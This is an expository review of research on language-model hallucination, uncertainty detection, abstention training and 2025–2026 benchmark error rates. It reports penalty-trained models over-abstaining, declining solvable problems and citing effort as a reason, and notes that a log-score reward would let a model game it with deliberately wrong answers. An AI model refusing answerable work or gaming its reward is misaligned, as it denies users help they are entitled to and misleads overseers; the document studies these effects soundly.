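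Varying the evidence matters because calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose a model diagnoses patients correctly 20% of the time from their history and 80% of the time once it also has their blood tests. If the two situations are equally common, a constant confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show that ordering the tests would make the diagnosis more reliable.

For Kimi K2.6, a large open model, the training raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84 on real emergency admissions with one of four abdominal diseases, and improved the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105. Rescaling the model's original confidence, without the training, achieved much of the Brier improvement, bringing the score to 0.124, but left AUROC at 0.69. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the training raised AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.79.

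The training needed questions with known answers, and the test problems came from the same datasets as the training problems. A hospital that sees the same few diseases every week could probably meet those conditions, but a general chatbot can't for most of what people ask it.

### Errors that look like knowledge

These methods help less when a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found such errors even on facts a model had learned. They selected facts that the model stated correctly every time when asked directly, then asked for them in other ways until some answers were wrong. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers had high certainty. To check that the model had learned the facts, they adjusted its activations to favor true answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on these facts but less than 8% of the errors on facts the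 model had never answered correctly.

They used three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Newer, much larger models also get questions wrong when they have the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models had to choose between two candidate answers and, separately, answer two questions about the facts behind the choice. When GPT-5.2 had both facts right, it still chose wrongly 6.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 2.6% of the time. Those rates are low, but the models nearly always had both facts right, so 53% of GPT-5.2's wrong choices and 36% of Claude's were errors of this kind, which a test for missing knowledge would not have detected.

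Errors that a model repeats are also hard to detect. For each question that a model got wrong, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers and separated the errors that stayed the same every time from those that varied. They then measured how well each kind of signal distinguished the errors from right answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on science questions:

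| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on a different dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary across samples and the worst at detecting errors that repeat, because it only compares the answers with one another. Probes can still partly predict repeated errors, so the model's activations contain some information about them that resampling can't reveal.

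Tan and colleagues tested families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that pattern has continued, repeated errors, which are the hardest to detect, make up a growing share of the errors in today's models, but the models tested are too old to show whether it has.

The last row of the table suggests a way around the problem, because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Comparing answers with a second model can therefore expose some of the errors that the first model repeats, though running the second model costs money.

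*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for why the signal fails where it does. It argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge and reveal much less about whether its answer is true. The Karpathy example fits this well. If this is right, probes should detect when a model invents an answer from nothing, but not when it strongly recalls a popular misconception.

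Unfamiliar subjects cause two problems. The detector may meet questions unlike those it trained on, as in the drop from 0.79 to 0.73 for probes on repeated errors. The model itself may also know very little about the subject. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that AUROC for factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85, but was only 0.68 to 0.72 in one study of biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The paper treats biographies as similar to questions about obscure facts, where users most need a warning. A single comparison across different studies can't establish how much the model's lack of knowledge affects detection.

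### How much error the signal could remove

Yona and colleagues at Google Research and Tel Aviv University believe that models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and that models have improved much less at recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that recognizing these gaps is inherently difficult. Their main evidence is the AUROC range above, and they use a simulation to show the effects of this weakness.

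The simulated model is well calibrated, gets 75 of 100 questions right, and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its wrong answers from 25 to 5, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of them. It then gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declines 59 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, the same reduction would cost about 28% of the right answers. The cost falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95, which they say is far above any published method for questions that depend on knowledge. (Tan and colleagues did exceed 0.95 on some trivia questions, but only for errors that vary.)

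A company might instead decide how many right answers it is willing to lose. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a company that gives up 5% of its right answers could remove about 19% of its errors at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 43% at 0.85. The same assumption reproduces the 52% in the simulation.

Leading models did better than the simulated one in an experiment from late 2025. The double check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA removed about 68% of the errors and about 14% of the right answers from both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model that lost the same share of right answers would lose only 38% of its errors at an AUROC of 0.71 and 65% at 0.85. On this test of hard factual questions, the two models therefore performed at or slightly above the top of the range that Yona and colleagues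 report.

A crude signal can remove about two-thirds of the errors on this kind of question, which suggests that models have some ability to tell when they are likely to be wrong. In most of the remaining third, the model gave matching wrong answers. A method that also read the models' activations might catch some of these, but the experiment didn't include one, so its result is only a lower bound on what such signals can do.

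Yona and colleagues recognize that others expect better probes to close the gap, but they propose that models no longer have to choose between answering and abstaining. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, abstaining on all of them discards the 60% that are right. The model could instead give every answer with a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure". They want the doubt expressed to match how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. They consider this achievable in principle because that likelihood depends only on the model and not on the truth, although current models do it badly.

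If models expressed their internal uncertainty faithfully, many hallucinations would become answers marked as guesses, but repeated errors would remain. A model that names the same wrong city every time would be faithful to its internal state if it gave that answer without a caveat. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can correct them. The results with a second model suggest that an outside check can also catch some of them.

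## Training models to say "I don't know": results and costs

Even people who agree that models carry some signal of their own errors can disagree about whether training can teach models to use it to decide when to say "I don't know." Researchers have tried several methods. If reliability is an easy problem that developers haven't prioritized, these methods should remove many errors, lose few correct answers and keep working on subjects outside the training questions. If it is a hard problem, the gains should shrink or vanish when the subject changes.

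### Fine-tuning on a model's own mistakes

One way to teach a model to admit ignorance is to find out which questions it gets wrong and train it to say it is unsure about them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the key. They then wrote out each question with its correct answer, added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. At test time, the model gives an answer and then completes a sentence beginning "I am". In a variant, they still trained the model on the correct answers but didn't use them to assign the labels. Instead, they asked the model each question ten times and labeled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This variant generally did slightly better.

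The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters and are now old. On exam subjects outside its training, the largest model was better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones than a model with ordinary fine-tuning (77.4 against 67.4, where 100 is perfect). But ordinary fine-tuning scored higher in two of the six tests on unfamiliar subjects, so in 2023 the skill transferred often but not dependably.

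The labels also go out of date, because they describe what the model knew before fine-tuning. A developer has to collect them again for each new version. More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, which grades the answers the model gives during training.

### Penalizing wrong answers

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) kept 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", but subtracted a penalty λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximizes this reward answers only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), by the same reasoning as in OpenAI's proposal for benchmarks. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10.

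They trained a separate model for each penalty. For mathematics, they used Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. For medicine, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 short exam questions from MedMCQA and also tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length. Each baseline is the same model trained without a penalty.

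| Test | Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| MATH | 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| MATH | 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |
| MedMCQA | 0 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| MedMCQA | 5 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| MedQA (not trained on) | 0 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| MedQA (not trained on) | 1 | 42.8% | 32.8% | 24.4% |
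| MedQA (not trained on) | 5 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 94.4% |

The small penalty worked very well in mathematics. The model avoided about six wrong answers for each right one it gave up, whereas withholding answers at random would have cost almost eight right answers for each wrong one. (The true error rates are a little lower than the table suggests, because 10% to 21% of the "wrong" answers differed from the key only in notation.)

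In medicine, the same penalty led the model to withhold about two right answers for every three wrong ones. Random withholding would have lost about one right answer for each wrong one, so the model had learned only a little about which of its answers to withhold. The ratio was almost identical on MedQA, although the model abstained only half as often there. What it had learned therefore carried over to questions in a very different form, but how often it abstained did not. A hospital that had set its error rate using the short questions would have got a different rate on MedQA's long ones. Both sets are about medicine, so this is a fairly gentle test of transfer.

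Mohamadi and colleagues also measured over-abstention by testing the model trained without a penalty on the problems that the others declined. On MATH, it solved 34% of those the penalty-1 model declined and 75% of those the penalty-10 model declined. In a further experiment, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained about 70% of the time on some logic puzzles that a model trained without a penalty solved in every attempt. A penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything.

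The reasons models gave for abstaining did little to show whether they were avoiding an error or giving up on a puzzle they could have solved. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers read, the model cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long", and the wording was similar in both cases.

One argument that the fix takes little computing is that the penalty stage used at most 33 hours of GPU time for each medical model. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports that a small model can learn to do more than refuse. Training rewarded its 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on questions that lacked necessary information and for correctly explaining the problem, and the model kept its performance on answerable questions.

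### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is, leaving the user to decide what to do with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained for this with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

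p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the c at the start, an honest model's expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is zero both for an answer certain to be right and for one certain to be wrong. This explains how training on the Brier score alone could drive a model's accuracy to 0%, as it did in the experiments on reward functions described earlier. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would bring the problem back even with the c. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

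Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two Wikipedia passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions to vary how much of the needed information the model had. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
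|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness alone was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The AUROC also held up on the other six sets, which is the best evidence among these studies that a trained skill can carry over to new subjects. But an AUROC of 0.68 is still low, and the calibration error on those sets was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to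 more than 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with this reward still reached 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, which cut the text it wrote by more than half.

One variant lost accuracy on subjects other than mathematics, which testing on mathematics alone would not have revealed. Before training it on mathematics, the researchers showed it 500 examples of good reasoning about uncertainty. On mathematics, it was the best calibrated model and almost as accurate as the others. On other subjects, its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for correctness and 47.8% for the model before training.

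### Thresholds applied after training

Instead of training a model to abstain, a developer can withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods, with the threshold adjusted so that both systems answer the same number of questions. Otherwise, one system could have a lower error rate just because it answered fewer questions.

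The main comparison was with TruthRL, a training method with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Of the answers that TruthRL's abstentions replaced, 84.3% would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold based on semantic entropy, which a developer can estimate by sampling a few answers and comparing their meanings. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but only because the training had also taught the model to get more questions right. So the training taught the model almost nothing about when to abstain beyond what a developer could learn by sampling.

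Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained the model for accuracy alone and used a probe of its activations to withhold doubtful answers. For the same number of answers, its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The threshold for withholding answers was also easy to adjust, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining barely changed how often it answered. These results favor the view that engineering with existing techniques can fix the problem, at least for questions like those the developer used to fit the probe.

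A company may want a promise about its error rate as well. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to get one:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given, such as 10%, and a list of K possible thresholds.
2. Run the model on questions with known answers. For each threshold, count the n answers that would get through and the share of them that are wrong.
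3. Add a safety margin of √(ln(K/δ) ÷ 2n) to that share, where δ is the chance one is willing to take that the promise fails.
4. Use the most permissive threshold for which the total is still within the limit. If there is none, report that the model can't meet the limit.

Suppose there are 20 thresholds, δ is 5%, and 3% of the answers that get through are wrong. With 1,000 such answers, the margin is 5.5 points and the total is 8.5%, so the threshold qualifies. With 200, the margin is 12.2 points and it doesn't. (The proof requires the company to fix the thresholds in advance. The algorithm that Dong and Shinnou print tries every confidence score in the sample without widening the margin, so the proof doesn't cover it.)

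The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the ones in the sample. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested a simpler threshold, without a guarantee, by calibrating it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applying it to PopQA, which deliberately includes obscure subjects. When the threshold was supposed to let through only answers with more than a 75% chance of being right, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA was safe, but made the models more cautious than necessary. A general chatbot constantly faces the riskier shift, from familiar questions to obscure ones, because its developer has mainly checked its answers to questions that people had already checked.

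### What ordinary reasoning training does

The results so far come from deliberate attempts to teach abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models learn to abstain without such training. Its test contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, because nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, or necessary information is missing. In one, a user asks how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the math questions by deleting all but the last sentence of a problem.

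AbstentionBench tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. The 24% average drop in abstention mentioned earlier came from comparing two models that had extra training in reasoning with versions that lacked it, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed uncertainty but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining. An automatic grader judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

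This seems to count against the view that better models will solve the problem by themselves. It counts much less against the claim that developers haven't tried, because the reasoning training rewarded only right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues could test each stage of post-training separately in one series of open models, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers was one of the stages that reduced abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise holds that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but don't say so.

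In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the doubts a model writes while reasoning to decide when to stop it, which requires no access to the model's internals. They compared what models wrote about 400 sound problems with what they wrote about the same problems with information removed, and collected 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Their program counts these phrases as the model reasons and stops it when they become too frequent. A developer can then have the system abstain or ask the user for the missing detail.

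To set the limit, the developer runs the model on sound problems only and records the highest frequency each one reaches. With 99 problems and a limit set at the 95th lowest of these values, the program will wrongly stop at most 5% of similar sound problems. Because this uses only sound problems, the developer doesn't have to foresee every way a question can be defective. Xie and colleagues tested the method on 12 open reasoning models with questions that differed from the calibration problems, and it worked best in mathematics. The method can't help with a false birthday or any other error the model makes without writing down a doubt.

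### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A chatbot should require more confidence to answer a question about a drug dose than one about a film title, so its threshold for answering needs to be adjustable on request. The evidence that models can do this is discouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of up to 100 points. On school mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. The four models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the penalty rose, perhaps because they were less confident about the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

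Training did not easily make a model adjust its abstention rate to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on varying penalties and stated the penalty in each question, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties. The rate moved by 34 points across models that were each trained for a single penalty.

Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of short factual questions. When he added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," abstention rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point with that line, and lowered it by 5.5 points without it. On average, the models made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of the questions (40% for one model), for instance by declining at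 a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

This goes further than the earlier finding that an "Unknown" option inflates abstention on true-or-false questions. The rise in abstention from 20% to 91% was mostly a reaction to the wording, not a sign that the models had become careful. According to Moon, *I-CALM*, which states rewards and asks for humility in the prompt without any training, similarly found that whether the prompt rewarded abstaining mattered much more than the size of the penalty. With a threshold of 50% and the extra line, the models also answered only 7% of the questions. An external threshold on their recalibrated confidence let them answer 46%, and 71% of those answers were right, although Moon did the calibration on the same questions.

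A lack of self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was right and asked whether it should give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Developers can easily use a separate program to compare the probability with the threshold, as long as they can get a good probability from the model.

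Moon also tried to train the rule into one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which wasn't in the training, the model answered fewer questions than at 50%, when it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions the model answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%, and the extra thresholds didn't prevent this. Because a harmless instruction can undo it, the trained abstention is a weak safeguard. A single run with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better, scoring above zero at an unseen threshold, so the failure may be partly due to OLMo 3 or this training recipe.

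### Caution that disappears in practical advice

Commercial models can be just as sensitive to context. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four commercial models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) six scenarios in which companies' use of AI was correlated with some outcome, but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, each model pointed this out in 92% to 100% of its responses. When the prompt asked for practical advice, each did so in 7% to 18%. Of the responses to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or its justification, only 1 in 200 included the warning.

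Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, and the warning reappeared in 71% to 100% of cases. He concludes that the models still have the ability to be cautious, but practical requests suppress it. However, the follow-up question nearly names the missing consideration, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice the problem without help, and a manager who knew to ask that question would hardly need the warning.

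The experiment is narrow, with six scenarios on one topic, but it is one of the few here that tested models companies were selling in 2026. It supports the view that models have the necessary ability and that training for helpfulness interferes with it. It also shows why models that score well on an abstention test may not do as well in ordinary use, where people mostly want to be told what to do.

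### Reasoning, recall and scale

The two positions can be tested by whether models trained with a penalty for wrong answers score well above zero or only approach it by refusing nearly every question. Mohamadi and colleagues found both results, depending on the subject. On MATH, with a penalty of 10, training raised the score per 100 questions from −26 to +35. On MedQA, with a penalty of 5, it raised the score from −185 to +0.8, almost entirely by making the models refuse to answer.

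The medical model's 52.5% accuracy means that it knew about 37 answers in 100, if we assume, crudely, that it either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options. A model that could identify those 37 questions and answer only them would have scored 37. The two models differ in size as well as subject, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the evidence that a model can detect that it is going wrong more easily in a long calculation than in recalling a fact. The results therefore give optimists support in mathematics and pessimists support in factual recall, where most people first encounter hallucinations.

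Nearly all of the training experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception is Kimi K2.6, which Li, Shung and Stadie trained to signal when it needed more evidence. Outside researchers can't retrain the leading commercial models, so they can test only the effects of prompting. It is hard to say which way the reliance on small models biases the results. AbstentionBench found almost no benefit from model size, but in three of the model families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when he supplied the probability. On SimpleQA, moving from OpenAI's o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a far better tradeoff than training the small medical models did, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training for abstention from other differences between the two OpenAI models.

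## Error and abstention rates in released models, 2025 to 2026

Independent testers and developers both publish error rates for released models. Developers' figures require more caution because developers choose the questions, the older model used for comparison and the results they announce. Independent testers have less reason to favor any one model, but their scores can still shift when they change their questions or grading.

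### What developers report

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. o3 also answered more of them correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The result conflicted with the expectation that reliability improves automatically with capability, but the trend reversed four months later, when a GPT-5 model made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

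In May 2026, OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

Both figures are relative, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rates. A fall of 52.5% could take a model from 20 false claims per hundred to 9.5, or from 2 to about 1. The number of false claims also depends on how much a model writes, and OpenAI describes the new model's answers as less verbose. If the new model made a quarter fewer claims in total, the share that were false would have fallen by only 37%.

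In OpenAI's own example of the improvement, a user shows the model some algebra and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.5 Instant first replies that the work is correct, then substitutes the user's solution into the equation, finds that it fails, locates the mistake and solves the problem correctly. The older model also found that the solution failed but wrongly concluded that the equation had no real solution. The new answer is clearly better, but its first line would still mislead a student who read no further.

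In September 2026, OpenAI also reported a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But these announcements use different tests, so we can't combine their figures into one series.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The most useful independent series comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual knowledge, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. Each question has a short, exact answer. For a question on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partially right and "28.0" is wrong.

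Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions. The two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The second is the conditional hallucination rate, with partially correct answers included in the denominator. The net score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The prompt doesn't state this threshold, so each model has to apply its own.

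The conditional rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, though people often misread it as a share of all questions. At launch in November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

### A year of scores

The table gives the published figures as shares of all questions. Where Artificial Analysis gives only some of the figures, the rest are calculated. The first four rows come from Jackson and colleagues. The row for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a few days later, uses the accuracy and net score reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The September 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the November figures from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last column ignores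 partially correct answers.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Conditional hallucination rate | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Nov 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 54% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
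| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 7% | about 85% | 57% |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 74% |
| Nov 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Nov 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.)

At launch, only 3 of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 44, and in November Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54 on a revised set of questions. A change of this size in one year is hard to reconcile with the claim that hallucination has barely improved.

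Anthropic and Google reduced errors in different ways. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy on the original questions rose from 36% to 67% and errors fell from 31% to 24%, even though the newer model declined to answer much less often. Between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by only about 6 points, while errors fell from about 40% to 5%. Most of that drop came from the newer model declining to answer questions it couldn't answer correctly.

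The conditional rate of Anthropic's models rose from 49% to 73%, which could mean that they became more prone to guessing, but the rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose Claude 4.1 Opus had learned the answers to 20 of the 33 questions per hundred that it declined or answered only in part, with nothing else changed. It would still have made 31 errors, but its conditional rate would have risen from 31 out of 64 to 31 out of 44, or 70%. The conditional rate is therefore a poor measure of progress unless it is reported with accuracy.

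The test proposed earlier was whether models can score above zero when a wrong answer loses 9 points. With that penalty applied to the table, GPT-5 scores about −406 points per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 about −130 in November, and Gemini 4 Carbon about +18. More than 90% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were right, which a positive score requires. This isn't quite the proposed test, because the questions differ from SimpleQA's and the prompt didn't state the penalty. The result is still strong evidence that a model can answer more than half of a set of difficult factual questions and rarely be wrong.

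### Changes in the test and a disputed figure

Some of the change in scores over the year comes from the test itself. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, half the original number, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on it because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. Claude Fable 5.1's net score, however, rose slightly, from 43 to 46.

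Part of the question set is public, so a developer could have trained on it, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Across the 86 models tested when version 1.1 launched, average scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was about 53% at launch and 56% on a page that Artificial Analysis published in March 2026. The same page listed a conditional rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus with reasoning, which looks like a data fault given the model's original results. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its tests and reported slightly higher scores on the affected evaluations. Differences of two or three points between dates therefore mean very little, but these irregularities could not explain a fall in errors from 40% to 5%.

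A more serious discrepancy concerns the lowest hallucination rate reported for a leading model. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it describes as unreleased, and calls this the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. But Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. The most likely explanation is that the article gave Argon's figure for Carbon.

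Whichever model it belongs to, the 4.2% is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. At 45% accuracy, the model would have answered 4.2% of the other 55% incorrectly, or about 2.3% of all questions, and declined or only partly answered about 53%.

Argon's true accuracy is probably close to 45%, although that figure is only the article's cutoff. The third-highest net score is 46, and Argon is not in the top three. With a conditional rate of about 4%, it would have made the top three if its accuracy were above roughly 49%. So if the article's cutoff applies to Argon, its accuracy is between 45% and about 49%.

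### Whether the spread reflects a choice

In mid-2026, models of similar general ability had very different conditional rates. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the blog arrowtsx.dev, gives these rates, which it attributes to Artificial Analysis: 28% for GLM-5.2 (an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai), 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 scored only 4 points below GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's measure of overall ability.

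The launch results already ranged from 26% to 81%, so a range this wide isn't limited to one blog post. The individual figures are less certain. For example, Fable 5's 48% is hard to reconcile with the 65% accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed for it in September, because together they would imply a net score of about 48, when the leader had 44. The two figures may come from different model settings or different versions of the grading.

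The post argues that size is the cause, because huge models learn to always have an answer. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both have one to two trillion parameters, since Opus 4.8's rate is less than half of GPT-5.5's. A difference in training seems more likely. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) observed that Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated little, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because they knew more. If some companies can build a leading model that often declines to answer, the others could presumably move in that direction too.

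Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative than comparing models with equal general ability. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, but Grok 4 gave 10 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about people, places and other entities, found a larger gap between two small models from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more often.

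These pairs don't establish that abstaining leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, though they suggest it. Llama may be able to answer more questions correctly than Gemma but have abstained on some of them. To find out, we would have to make the model that abstained more answer every question and count how many more it got right.

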